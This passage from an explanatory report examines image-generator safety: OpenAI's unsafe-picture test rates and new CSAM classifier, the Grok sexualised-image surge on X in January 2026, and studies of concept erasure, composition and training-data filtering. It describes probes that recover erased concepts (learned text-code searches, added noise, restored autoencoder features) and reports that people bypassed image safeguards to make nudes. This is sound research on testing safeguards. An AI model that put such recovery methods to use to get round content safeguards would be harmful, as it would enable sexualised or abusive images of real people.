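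Some of these figures are based on very few pictures. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with a set of 193 prompts and one unsafe picture shown, compared with four for the previous version, ChatGPT Images 2.0. The 0% for extremism is consistent with a set of only 39 prompts. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the new models and the old one in the share of unsafe pictures shown, and it warns that the automated labels may contain errors.

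The rates also don't measure how many unsafe pictures reach users, because most people don't write prompts designed to defeat the safeguards. But The Next Web reports that, according to OpenAI, people create more than 3 billion images a week with its models. At that volume, one failure in a million would still mean about 3,000 unsafe pictures a week.

In October 2026, researchers reported that people could bypass the safeguards on recent OpenAI and Google image models to produce nude pictures, according to an Ars Technica story summarised in gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026).

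### A classifier for new abuse images

Much of the layered approach depends on classifiers, and companies have rarely published how well theirs detect CSAM. OpenAI (2026) did so on 16 November, when it released a new classifier with a model card, a document that explains how a developer built and tested a model. The classifier looks for abuse images that nobody has identified before, and separately flags those that may be AI-generated. OpenAI trained and tested it with NCMEC's help, using restricted data from past cases. It illustrates the point about filters, since this network had to learn from abuse images to recognise them.

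OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the company's existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100, so each flag would be almost twice as likely to be right.

Newsroom America also gives results from three companies that tried the classifier early, though each measured something different. At fal, which runs image models for other developers, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM, but this does not show how much the classifier missed. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, but this does not measure false alarms. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, which also depends on the company's ban rules.

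The average results don't show the large differences in detection between racial groups. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main signal caught 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. Other companies don't publish comparable figures, so nobody can tell whether their classifiers do better. The article praises OpenAI for disclosing the gap. One of its authors, Camille François, works at ROOST, which makes free online safety tools and helps to distribute the classifier.

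ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) lists further limits from the model card. The classifier performs less well on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI had not tested it on video. The share of correct flags can also differ greatly between a test and real uploads.

For example, suppose a classifier flags 90% of abusive images and 0.1% of harmless ones. In a test with 1,000 of each, it flags 900 abusive images and one harmless one, so nearly all its flags are correct. If a company then runs it on a million uploads, of which 10 are abusive, it flags nine of those and about 1,000 harmless images. Fewer than 1% of its flags are now correct, because abusive images are much rarer among the uploads than in the test.

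For this reason, a company can't close the account of everyone whose picture a classifier flags. OpenAI gives the tool only to approved organisations that have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC.

### Judging the request as well as the picture

Removing a concept affects every request in the same way, so a model that can't draw a naked body can't draw one for an anatomy lesson either. A developer who keeps the concept can decide whether to allow each request based on who is in the picture, what the user has uploaded and what the user wants to change.

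A clothing shop may want a picture of an invented model in a swimsuit, while another user may want to put a classmate in one without her consent. The finished pictures could look much the same, so removing the concept would block both requests or neither. A service that examines the prompt together with any uploaded photograph might allow the first and refuse the second. It would still have to guess about consent, because neither the prompt nor the photograph proves it.

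A service can also answer a doubtful request with a harmless picture instead of refusing it. In OpenAI's test, 77% of the prompts written to break its rules produced a harmless picture. Blocking lawful requests is a real drawback of this approach, but the test doesn't measure how often that happens because it included no prompts that OpenAI meant to be lawful.

### Grok's image editing in January 2026

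These advantages depend on the company using its control effectively. The company behind Grok, the AI system built into Elon Musk's social network X, did not. In late December 2025, Musk announced a feature that let X users edit pictures on the platform with one click, and its use rose sharply on 29 December.

In *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children*, published on 22 January, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok's image feature produced about 3 million photorealistic, sexualised pictures of people on X from 29 December to 8 January, or 190 a minute. The researchers took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images the feature produced on X in those 11 days. An AI tool flagged 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, as photorealistic, sexualised pictures of people, and the researchers applied that share to the total.

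To find sexualised pictures of children, they used AI to help select images, then checked by hand whether the person was clearly under 18. They found 101 in the sample, or about 23,000 in total. With so few cases, the estimate is less certain, and a standard calculation gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. The count would leave out teenagers who did not look clearly under 18.

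The definition of "sexualised" covered sexual positions and situations, but also anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. The 3 million therefore includes pictures that many services would allow, and the 23,000 is not a count of CSAM, which the researchers took steps to avoid viewing. They didn't have the prompts or original photographs, so they could not tell how many pictures were edits of real photographs, how many people had consented, or whether an original was already sexualised. The AI tool scored 95% on F1, a measure that combines how many of its flags are right with how many target images it finds, so its errors alone are unlikely to explain a share as high as 65%.

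X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January, after widespread condemnation, but those users could still make the same images. On 14 January, 16 days after the surge began, the company added technical restrictions on editing pictures to undress people. The sample ends before either change, so it can't show how well they worked.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not examine Grok's earlier safeguards, so its count doesn't show whether they failed or the company had never set any. For adults in revealing clothing, it seems more likely that the company had set none. Occasional failures of a working filter would not leave two thirds of the sample sexualised, and the company added restrictions on undressing people only after the outcry. The pictures of children, which made up 0.5% of the sample, are harder to interpret because they could reflect either a filter that missed many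 requests or no filter at all.

The episode is therefore strong evidence that a company that controls a service won't necessarily use layered checks, but only weak evidence that such checks can't work. It also shows how quickly the harm can spread when the same company runs the generator and the platform where the pictures appear. Removing nudity from Grok's model might have prevented some of the most explicit results, but users could still have put people in bikinis unless the developer had removed swimwear too.

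### Beyond the company's servers

None of these layers restricts people who run an open-weight model on their own computers, because no company sees their prompts or uploaded photographs and there is no account to close.

Some of the same tools can still help after a picture has been made. A social network can run a classifier on uploads regardless of which generator made them, and OpenAI's new tool is available to approved organisations for that purpose. But this does nothing about pictures that people keep to themselves or share through channels without such checks.

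## Do some edits remove more than others?

Some edits may make a model forget a concept, while others only hide it. One method might block a word but leave the model able to draw what the word describes, while another might destroy that ability. To find out, researchers have to run the same tests on several models edited with different methods.

Lu and colleagues did this with seven edits of Stable Diffusion 1.4, generating more than 100,000 pictures. Six have already come up: UCE, RECE, STEREO, gradient ascent, ESD-x (the version of ESD for the cross-attention layers) and ESD-u (the version for the rest of the denoiser). The seventh, Task Vector, trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more readily, then moves the original's parameters the opposite way. If the training raises a parameter from 1.0 to 1.3, for example, the edit might lower it to 0.7.

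Five of the study's seven authors helped develop ESD, UCE or Task Vector, but ESD and UCE performed poorly, so there is little reason to suspect that the team favoured its own methods.

### Avoiding a concept or making it unlikely

A prompt makes some pictures more likely. Suppose a model without a prompt draws a dog 10% of the time, a wolf 10% and a landscape 80%. The prompt "dog" multiplies the weight of dogs by 100, wolves by 10 and landscapes by 0.1. The weights are then 10, 1 and 0.08, so about 90% of the pictures show a dog.

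An edit could change the effect of the word "dog", which Lu and colleagues call guidance-based avoidance. If the word now gives dogs a hundredth of their usual weight and does nothing to the other pictures, dogs almost disappear. Alternatively, an edit could leave the word's effect alone and make dogs rare whatever the input, say 0.01% of unprompted pictures instead of 10%. Lu and colleagues call this destruction-based removal.

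| | Dog | Wolf | Landscape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no prompt | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Original model, "dog" | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| After avoidance, "dog" | 0.1% | 11% | 89% |
| After destruction, "dog" | 1% | 91% | 8% |

Someone who only typed "dog" would think both edits had worked. But after avoidance, any other input that favours dogs as strongly as the old prompt did would bring them back to 90%. After destruction, the same input would produce a dog only 1% of the time, and getting back to 90% would take an input that favours dogs 1,000 times as strongly. Destruction in this sense makes a concept much harder to reach without quite removing it.

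The pictures a model produces in place of an erased concept can also help show whether the concept was removed or only avoided. In the example, the model that avoids dogs draws whatever it usually draws, while the model that has lost them nearly always draws the closest thing it has left, a wolf. Lu and colleagues made edits of increasing strength and compared the results. Gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to produce the same replacement consistently, while the two versions of ESD produced more varied pictures. The researchers treat a consistent replacement only as supporting evidence of removal, because avoidance can also produce one. UCE, for instance, redirects a concept to a replacement that the developer chooses.

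### What each probe supplies

Each probe in the study gives the edited model a different kind of help. An automatic search tests whether any text code still makes the model draw the concept. Lu and colleagues used two such searches. *SuMa* explains that one common type of search covers a narrower range of codes than another, and that many edits withstand the narrower type but only a few withstand the wider one.

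Giving the edited model a picture with a piece missing, or one that the unedited model has begun, tests what the denoiser does when the concept is already visible. An edit that only changes how the model responds to words may not change that behavior. Adding extra noise gives the model no information about the concept beyond what is in the ordinary prompt.

The table shows the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column shows accuracy on unrelated concepts. The unedited model had completed the first tenth of the steps for the unfinished pictures.

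| Edit | Ordinary prompt | Wider search | Narrower search | Unfinished picture | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 42.7% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 37.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 36.5% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 32.5% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
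| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

With ordinary prompts, fewer than five percentage points separate the best edit from the worst. With the wider search, the gap is 70 points.

An edit that does well on one probe may do poorly on another. RECE held up well against the narrower search, but the wider one recovered the concept in more than half the pictures. STEREO completed the concept only 3.2% of the time when the unedited model had done the first tenth of the generation, but 21.2% of the time when that model had done the first fifth. For gradient ascent, the same change raised the rate only to 3.2%. Task Vector resisted the searches but still filled in a recognisable *Starry Night*.

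The methods also ranked differently when the models filled in missing regions of a picture. Lu and colleagues scored how well the new part, without its surroundings, matched the concept's name. The unedited model scored about 29, UCE 26.9, gradient ascent 24.8, ESD-u 23.9 and STEREO 22.7. ESD-u did better than gradient ascent on this test, although it did much worse on nearly everything else. A difference of one point may not mean much, since this kind of score did not always agree with the classifier.

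The published version of the study adds a probe that uses a small separate network, trained to recognise the concept in unfinished pictures, to steer the model towards that concept. Lu and colleagues report that this probe revealed traces of the concept even in models that had withstood other probes. Even an edit that passes every current test may therefore not have removed the concept completely.

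### How much of the concept came from the probe?

The wider search learns its code from pictures of the concept. *Erased or Dormant?* lists the technique behind it among methods for personalising a generator, which people use to make it draw something of their own, such as a pet. The search can therefore add information about the concept as well as find what is already in the model, so the 71% for UCE doesn't measure how much of the concept the edit left behind. An unfinished picture of a church can also add information, because it already contains some of the church.

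The comparison between edits is more informative, because the edited models were all given the same kind of unfinished picture to complete, so the pictures can't explain the difference in results. Starting from pictures at the same stage, the UCE models produced a recognisable version of the concept 43% of the time and the gradient ascent models 1% of the time.

General damage might explain some of the drop, but not all of it. Gradient ascent also made the model worse at drawing unrelated concepts, and that general decline would make its churches worse too. But its accuracy on unrelated concepts was only about 30% lower than UCE's. A proportional drop would have taken the rate for unfinished pictures from 43% to about 30%. It fell to 1%, so gradient ascent must have suppressed the erased concept in particular.

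The strongest evidence of avoidance comes from the noise probe, since it supplies no pictures and no specially chosen input. It brought the concept back in 22% to 31% of cases for UCE and the two versions of ESD. Some of that success came from making several tries and keeping the picture that best matched the concept. But even a standard generation method, which adds a moderate amount of fresh noise at each step, produced the erased concept in 13% to 20% of pictures from these three edits. Without fresh noise, the rate was close to zero.

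A developer who tested only without fresh noise could therefore report a nearly perfect edit, while a user who generated pictures with fresh noise would see the concept in between one in eight and one in five of them, without attacking the model. The information about the concept must have come from the edited model, because the user supplied only the prompt.

Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing erasure methods rely on avoidance. Seven edits are too few to support a claim about most methods, but "avoidance" describes UCE and both versions of ESD well. Gradient ascent is the clearest case of destruction. Task Vector and STEREO fall in between, and the team accepts that the division between avoidance and destruction is not absolute.

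### Restoring signals inside the network

A newer test, SAE-Audit, changes the edited model's internal activity while it draws. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, used it to see whether restoring a few signals would bring an erased concept back. (Zhuan Shi also led the work on NLCE, the editing method that tries to spare similar concepts.)

The test relies on sparse autoencoders. At each point in the picture, a layer's activity is a list of hundreds of numbers, and usually no single number stands for "cat". A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite this list as a combination of a few recurring patterns, called features. Suppose the list is (3, 4). It could be 3 times the pattern (1, 0) plus 4 times the pattern (0, 1), or 5 times the pattern (0.6, 0.8). An autoencoder limited to one pattern would use (0.6, 0.8). If that pattern appears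 mainly when the prompt mentions a cat, researchers can treat it as a signal for cats.

Shi, Wei and colleagues trained the autoencoders on the original model's activity and used them to examine both the original and edited models. They compared prompts that differed only in the concept, such as a cat and a dog in the same street. Suppose a feature measures 5 for the cat and 1 for the dog in the original model, but 1.5 and 1 in the edited one. The difference has shrunk from 4 to 0.5, so the edit has weakened that signal. They picked a few dozen features like this and added the original differences to the edited model's activity, without changing its parameters or the prompt. They then tested the result on scenes they had not used to choose the features.

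The audit requires the parameters of both the original and edited models. Someone with the original model could use it to draw the concept, so the test is useful for diagnosis but provides little evidence of what an ordinary user could do.

The team paired each of six edits (ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, MACE, and the newer SPEED and SDErasure) with each of 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. In 11 of the 78 pairs, the edited model still drew the concept too often for a test of recovery to make sense. Seven of those 11 pairs used SPEED. When simply asked for the concept, the edited models still drew it in 21% of all the candidate pictures, far more often than in Lu and colleagues' study.

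For the other 67 pairs, the audit used only prompts and starting noise for which the edit had worked, so the edited models start from 0% in this table. Each figure is the percentage of test pictures in which an automatic detector found the concept.

| What the test added | Objects | Painters' styles | Characters and logos | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Features the edit had weakened | 68% | 24% | 17% | 66% |
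| Random features | 4% | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| Another concept's features | 4% | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| The whole average difference in activity | 20% | 37% | 4% | 18% |
| *Unedited model, for comparison* | 100% | 71% | 94% | 91% |

Disturbing a network's activity might produce pictures that a detector could mistake for a cat, so the team also made a disturbance of the same size using randomly chosen features. The concept hardly ever appeared. In a separate version of the experiment, restoring the weakened features worked 22% of the time on average, compared with 4% for features that the edit had left alone. The concept's return therefore depends on which features the test restores.

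The team counted a concept as recovered if the chosen features beat the random ones by at least 20 percentage points and passed a statistical test. Recovery succeeded in 26 of 28 pairs for objects and nudity, 9 of 20 for characters and logos, and 5 of 19 for styles. All five style recoveries involved Georges Seurat, who painted in small dots. Monet's style was not recovered after any of the edits.

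Edits may only seem to remove styles more thoroughly than objects because styles depend on more features than the audit restores. Adding the whole average difference, instead of a few selected features, recovered styles more often (37% against 24%) and brought back brushwork like that of Van Gogh, Monet and Ernst Ludwig Kirchner. The choice of features also matters for objects, so a failed recovery is weak evidence that an edit removed anything. In a separate comparison on cats erased with UCE, another way of choosing features recovered the cat in 21 of 48 pictures, against 8 of 48 for the audit's method.

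### How far to trust the recoveries

Some of the high rates overstate what came back. In one set of tests, the detector found bicycles in every picture for four of the edits, but the pictures were full of repeated bicycle frames and the person in the prompt was nearly always missing. The rates for Seurat's style were also inflated. When the team added "a pointillist painting" to the classifier's possible answers, the share of pictures it labelled as Seurat fell from 94% to 19% for ESD-x and from 78% to 22% for UCE. It still labelled at least 75% of the unedited model's pictures as Seurat, which suggests that the edited models had recovered the dots but little else that the classifier associated with Seurat in particular.

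The recovery counts are also somewhat generous. Shi, Wei and colleagues ran the audit with two ways of choosing layers and counted a pair as recovered if either one worked. That gave 40 of the 67 pairs, compared with 22 and 37 when each was used alone. They had also seen some test results while developing the method, and they describe the main experiment as exploratory.

It therefore ran a new test with the method fixed in advance. For cats erased with UCE, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 new pictures (15%), and in none of the 48 pictures with random features. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but the rate is far below the 76% for the same pair in the main experiment. In another sample, three people judged whether each picture showed a recognisable cat in the scene that the prompt described. Ten of 20 pictures did, compared with 1 of 20 for random features. On a version of Flux,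 a newer generator, the detector found an erased dog breed in 11 of 48 pictures, against 8 of 48 with random features, a difference that could easily be chance.

Shi, Wei and colleagues also caution that the direction the audit adds comes from the original model, so it carries information about the concept. Adding it can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. The edited model might still have everything it needs to draw a cat except a working signal, or it might be drawing the cat from information the test supplies. The team says its results can't show which.

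However, the test adds the same numbers at every point of the picture, for every prompt, so those numbers can't specify a particular cat's outline or position. When a recognisable cat appears in the right scene, the edited model must have supplied both itself. It may have used a surviving ability to draw cats, or combined a more general ability to draw animals with a hint about fur and ears from the added numbers.

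A model trained without cats would normally be the best comparison, but it would be hard to use in this test. The edited model is a slightly changed copy of the original, so a signal from the original still has the same meaning in it. The activity in a model trained from scratch would be organized differently, so the same numbers could mean something else or nothing.

### What deeper edits cost

The best evidence that some edits remove more than others comes from the two versions of ESD, which have the same training target but change different layers. In SAE-Audit, recovery after ESD-u was no higher than after ESD-x for all 13 concepts, and it was often much lower. Cats came back in 10% of pictures after ESD-u and 74% after ESD-x, and fire hydrants in 18% and 69%. Lu and colleagues' wider search gave a similar result, with 32% after ESD-u and 66% after ESD-x. However, extra noise recovered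 the concept almost as often after ESD-u (28%) as after ESD-x (31%), so ESD-u seems to hide the concept better without destroying it. Both edits may also have been weaker than usual in SAE-Audit, which trained them for 200 steps instead of the 1,000 in the original ESD paper.

ESD-u's extra depth barely reduced its accuracy on unrelated concepts, which was 70%, compared with 71% for ESD-x. Only three edits in Lu and colleagues' study resisted every probe, with the wider search recovering the concept less than 7% of the time. Those three had the lowest accuracy on unrelated concepts: 60% for Task Vector, 53% for STEREO and 52% for gradient ascent, compared with 75% for UCE.

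Lu and colleagues suggest that destructive edits change the probabilities a model assigns to pictures so much that they distort neighbouring concepts. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) also found that erasing one concept can distort pictures of others. They attribute this to entanglement between concepts, such as the features that Snoopy and Mickey Mouse share.

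Developers may want an edit to remove some related concepts too. Lu and colleagues ask whether a model that has lost Van Gogh's style should also lose Edvard Munch's, which resembles it. Someone worried about imitations of Van Gogh might say yes, while an art teacher would probably say no. Current methods don't give developers enough control to choose, so the same result could count as thorough erasure or as damage.

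A shallow edit can also lower image quality, so a loss of quality doesn't necessarily mean that the edit went deeper. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) tested six methods, including UCE, ESD and MACE, with 5,056 prompts that combine objects with attributes such as size and colour. After an edit erased a broad category like vehicles, members of it such as cars still appeared in more than 80% of cases, even with the best method. The edits also disturbed other things in the picture. For example, a model edited to erase couches moved the colour blue from the couch to a potted plant.

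The trade-off between removing a concept thoroughly and preserving unrelated ones doesn't have to be as steep as these seven edits suggest. Task Vector resisted the wider search as well as STEREO did and kept more of the unrelated concepts, although STEREO did better against extra noise. Developers can also apply each method more or less strongly, and the study doesn't map out how that changes both the thoroughness of removal and the damage to other concepts. Its developers' figures suggest that VisualErase might do better than all of them, but neither Lu and colleagues nor Shi, Wei and colleagues tested it.

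Gradient ascent comes closest to removal in these experiments. When given unfinished pictures, a model edited this way completed the concept only 1% of the time. But Lu and colleagues did not test a model trained without the concept on the same pictures. If such a model completed the concept much more often, gradient ascent's low score would be partly due to damage to more general drawing skills.

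## Can a model draw what it was never shown?

A filter can remove every picture of a concept from the training data but leave pictures of its parts. If the data still includes people and burning cars, the model may be able to draw a person in a burning car. Combining separately learned concepts into an image unlike any in the training set is called composition. Filtering removes a concept from the model only if the model can't compose it from what it learned from the remaining pictures.

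Large generators are inconsistent at drawing what they were never shown. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 for animals in unusual colours. It produced lizards and goldfish in the requested colours, but for a panda it tended to change the background or the lighting instead of the animal.

### How a model learns to combine

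To find out when composition works, Okawa and colleagues trained small diffusion models on images of simple shapes. Each shape was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small, which makes eight combinations. The training set contained only four: large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. The researchers then asked the models to generate the other four.

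The model learned to draw all of them, but some took longer. After about 20 passes through the training data, it could draw blue shapes that differed in one property from something it had seen, such as a large blue triangle. The small blue triangle differs in two properties from everything in the training set, and the model could draw it only after about 40 passes.

That last ability appeared suddenly because a combination is right only if every part is right. Suppose a model gets the shape right 95% of the time, the size 95% and the colour 20%. If the errors are independent, it draws the whole combination correctly 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.2 = 18% of the time. If its accuracy on colour rises to 90%, that figure rises to 81%.

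Okawa and colleagues describe the same effect with a simple formula. If a model has a probability p of learning a skill at each step and never forgets it, the probability that it has learned all n skills after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

If a model has a 10% chance of learning each skill at each training step, it has a 65% chance of having learned one skill after 10 steps, but only a 28% chance of having learned all three. After 30 steps, the chances are 96% and 88%. A developer who tests a half-trained model could therefore conclude that it can't produce a harmful combination, although it would learn to with more training.

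Composition can also fail. In another experiment, the only small shapes in the training set were triangles. When asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles, because it had no examples from which to learn that size and shape were separate properties. A filter might therefore prevent a model from composing a harmful concept by removing the pictures that show a part of that concept on its own.

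The team also varied how many examples of a property the model saw. About 10 pictures of large blue circles, in a training set of around 5,000 images, were enough for it to start learning to change colours. Learning to change shapes took more examples. Okawa and colleagues suggest that an imperfect filter may be enough if it leaves fewer examples than the model needs. They caution against applying results from such a simple setting directly to large generators. However, a test on photographs of faces, which combined sex, hair colour and smiling, showed a broadly similar order of learning.

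### How many pictures a model needs

In *How Many Images Does It Take?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) estimated what they call the imitation threshold for large generators. This is the smallest number of training images a model needs to learn to produce a recognisable version of a particular person's face or artist's style.

To measure how many training images a model needs before it can imitate a person or an artist's style, Verma and colleagues compared different people within one model, because training many large models, each with a different number of pictures of the same person, would cost too much. They chose 400 celebrities, 400 politicians and two sets of 400 artists, some with no pictures in the training data and others with many thousands. To count the pictures, they searched the captions for each name and checked the images with a recognition program, since only about 60%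 of images whose captions gave a name showed that person or style. They then generated 1,000 pictures for each name and scored their similarity to real ones. The threshold is the number of training images at which the average score first jumps.

| Model | Training images | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model | 400 million | 626 | 449 | 416 | 412 |
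| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 2.3 billion | 399 | 284 | 304 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.3 billion | 371 | 302 | 302 | 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 5.85 billion | 617 | 385 | 330 | 292 |

The method assumes that a model learns about as much from 300 pictures of one politician as from 300 pictures of another. To check its estimates, the team trained models on new concepts with different numbers of images, and the thresholds were within 10% of the estimates. The estimates are still approximate. The one for celebrities in Stable Diffusion 1.1 typically changed by about 85 images when the team recalculated it from random subsets of names.

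The exceptions show why counting pictures is difficult. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (2024), an earlier version of the study, reports only 172 pictures of the actor Thandiwe Newton, but the model drew her fairly well. Another 12,177 pictures had captions that spelled her name "Thandie". The model drew Cacee Cobb poorly even though it had seen 706 pictures of her. She was alone in only six of them, so the model may have had trouble learning which face the name referred to.

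A threshold of a few hundred pictures is a demanding target for a filter, since a check like the one on GLIDE can't rule out that the filter missed far more. But these thresholds are for individual faces and styles, requested by name. The same number may not apply to a broad concept such as nudity, which a model can learn from pictures of many different people.

They also apply only to the original training. *Opt-In Art* (2024) describes a generator, trained on photographs and no paintings, that learned to imitate an artist's style with an adaptor trained on a few works. The model presumably learned most of what it needed, such as how to render colour, light and texture, from the photographs.

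### Training the same model on cleaner and dirtier data

Neither study shows how well filtering works against sexual or violent images. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested this by training one generator repeatedly on datasets with different shares of unsafe images.

The researchers started with 7.94 million captioned images, all made by other image generators. LlavaGuard, a model that classifies images by safety, flagged about 96,000 of them (1.2%) as unsafe. It counts nine categories as unsafe: hate, violence, sexual content, nudity, criminal planning, weapons or drugs, self-harm, animal cruelty, and disasters. The researchers removed the flagged images to make a dataset with 0% unsafe images, and duplicated them to make datasets with 5% and 9.6%. The image generator they trained had 1.2 billion parameters and a ready-made text encoder, and they used the same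 training settings for every dataset.

Each finished model then drew one picture for each of 10,000 prompts. A thousand of these were harmless, and the other 9,000 were adversarial, with 1,000 for each category. Four automatic judges, including LlavaGuard, assessed the pictures. These are LlavaGuard's results:

| Unsafe training images | Unsafe pictures, all prompts | Safe prompts | Adversarial prompts |
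|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% (original data) | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

More unsafe training images led to more unsafe pictures, but only when someone asked for them. For harmless prompts, the rate of unsafe pictures stayed around 1%, which the team attributes to mistakes by the judge. The effect also levelled off. Nearly doubling the share of unsafe training images, from 5% to 9.6%, added less than one percentage point to the rate of unsafe pictures.

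Friedrich and colleagues say that filtering removes about 35% of the risk from adversarial prompts. That figure compares the 0% dataset with the 5% one, which they created by repeating unsafe images. Compared with the original data, filtering lowered the rate from 22.8% to 18.3%, a reduction of about 20%.

The result held when the researchers retrained the 0%, 1.2% and 9.6% versions from a different random start, with the same order at every check from the halfway point on. They also report 25 results each for the 0% and 1.2% datasets, which averaged 17.7% and 21.8%. In both sets, the first row of the published table contains the same five numbers, in the same order, as the first column. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so some of the entries may be copying errors. A model three times as large gave almost the same rates as the original, 16.3% and 19.7%.

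### Proportion or number?

A developer with a huge dataset needs to know whether to limit the share of unsafe images or their total number. Friedrich and colleagues separated the two by also training on smaller datasets:

| Dataset | Unsafe share | Number of unsafe images | Unsafe pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,000 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |
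| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |

When the share of unsafe images stayed the same, training on a million images gave almost the same result as training on 8 million, although the smaller dataset had only an eighth as many unsafe images. The rate rose from 20.6% to 26.2% when unsafe images made up a larger share of the dataset but their number stayed the same. The smallest dataset doesn't quite fit this pattern, perhaps because a model trained on so few images is worse in other ways.

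This may be because a larger share also means more training on unsafe images. Every model trained for 100,000 steps on batches of 256 images, or 25.6 million images counting repeats. About 310,000 of those were unsafe at a 1.2% share and about 2.5 million at 9.6%, whatever the size of the dataset. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained a model on data with 0.6% unsafe images for twice as long. The rate hardly changed, while doubling the share to 1.2% added 1.6 points. This suggests that the share itself matters, but the evidence is a single run.

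Verma and colleagues' thresholds, however, are a reason not to assume that a fixed share would be equally safe in a dataset of several billion images, far larger than any that Friedrich and colleagues tested. For celebrities, the threshold is about one image in 640,000 for the model with the smallest training set and one in 9.5 million for Stable Diffusion 2.1. The share varies about fifteenfold, while the number of images varies less than twofold. The models also differ in design and training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size.

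The title *No Safe Dose* also slightly overstates the finding. The smallest nonzero share tested was 0.6%, or nearly 48,000 images, so the study can't show whether a few hundred would matter.

### Why nudity responded and hate did not

The overall rates combine categories that responded very differently to filtering. The first column of figures in this table gives each category's share of the unsafe images in the original data, and the others give its share of all the pictures that each model drew:

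| Category | Share of unsafe training images | Drawn after 0% | Drawn after 1.2% | Drawn after 9.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 27.9% | 2.71% | 4.54% | 5.07% |
| Sexual content | 13.7% | 2.39% | 3.20% | 3.88% |
| Violence | 14.3% | 4.98% | 5.47% | 7.11% |
| Weapons or drugs | 37.5% | 2.92% | 3.72% | 3.68% |
| Hate | 3.2% | 0.57% | 0.45% | 1.21% |
| Self-harm | 0.2% | 0.23% | 0.18% | 0.60% |

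Filtering the original data cut nudity by 40%, while hate and self-harm rose very slightly. Friedrich and colleagues explain that a model needs examples to learn what a naked body looks like, whereas hate often depends on context. A picture of one person humiliating another may contain only ordinary people, faces and gestures. A model can learn all of these from harmless pictures, and the prompt determines how it arranges them.

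Text in pictures is an even clearer case, because a model that can spell could write a slur on a wall even if its developer had removed every training picture that contained it. Newer generators can put words on signs and clothes, and CISPA, a German research centre for information security, describes offensive text in pictures as a risk that earlier safety methods largely overlooked.

Another reason filtering had so little effect on self-harm is that the original data contained only about 200 flagged images of it, compared with nearly 27,000 of nudity. When the researchers made the 9.6% dataset, they repeated images from the rare categories many more times, and the resulting model produced more than twice as many pictures of hate and of self-harm as the 0% model. The numbers are small, since 0.23% is only 23 pictures, but they suggest that training examples matter for these categories too.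 The judge may also have classified some pictures of self-harm as violence. In a sample of about 4,000 prompts, 68 prompts about self-harm led to unsafe pictures, far more than the judge's count for that category would suggest.

Filtering also didn't solve the problem of nudity. The model trained on 0% data produced an unsafe picture of some kind for 154 of the roughly 400 nudity prompts in the same sample, more than for any other category.

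### Where do the remaining unsafe pictures come from?

If the 0% dataset had no unsafe images, something else must explain why 16.6% of the pictures were unsafe. In the first version of the study, from May 2026, Friedrich and colleagues blamed the text encoder, which had learned from unfiltered text. After further tests, they concluded that the denoiser was probably composing unsafe pictures from safe parts. These are the results of changing one thing at a time:

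| Change to the 0% model | Unsafe pictures |
|---|---|
| None | 16.6% |
| Remove every training image that any of the four judges flagged | 13.6% |
| Train on real photographs instead of generated images | 23.1% |
| Use the text encoder CLIP | 14.7% |
| Use SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to suppress unsafe content | 9.6% |
| Fine-tune the finished model on safe images | 25.3% |

LlavaGuard could have missed some unsafe training images. At least two of the other three judges flagged 1.0% of the images it had passed. Friedrich and colleagues consider this far too little to explain the remainder, but their results show that 1.2% of unsafe images can add four points. Missed images could therefore explain the drop from 16.6% to 13.6% under the strictest filter. They are unlikely to explain the rest, because all four judges would have had to miss the same images, and LlavaGuard would then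 have had to flag similar content in the generated images.

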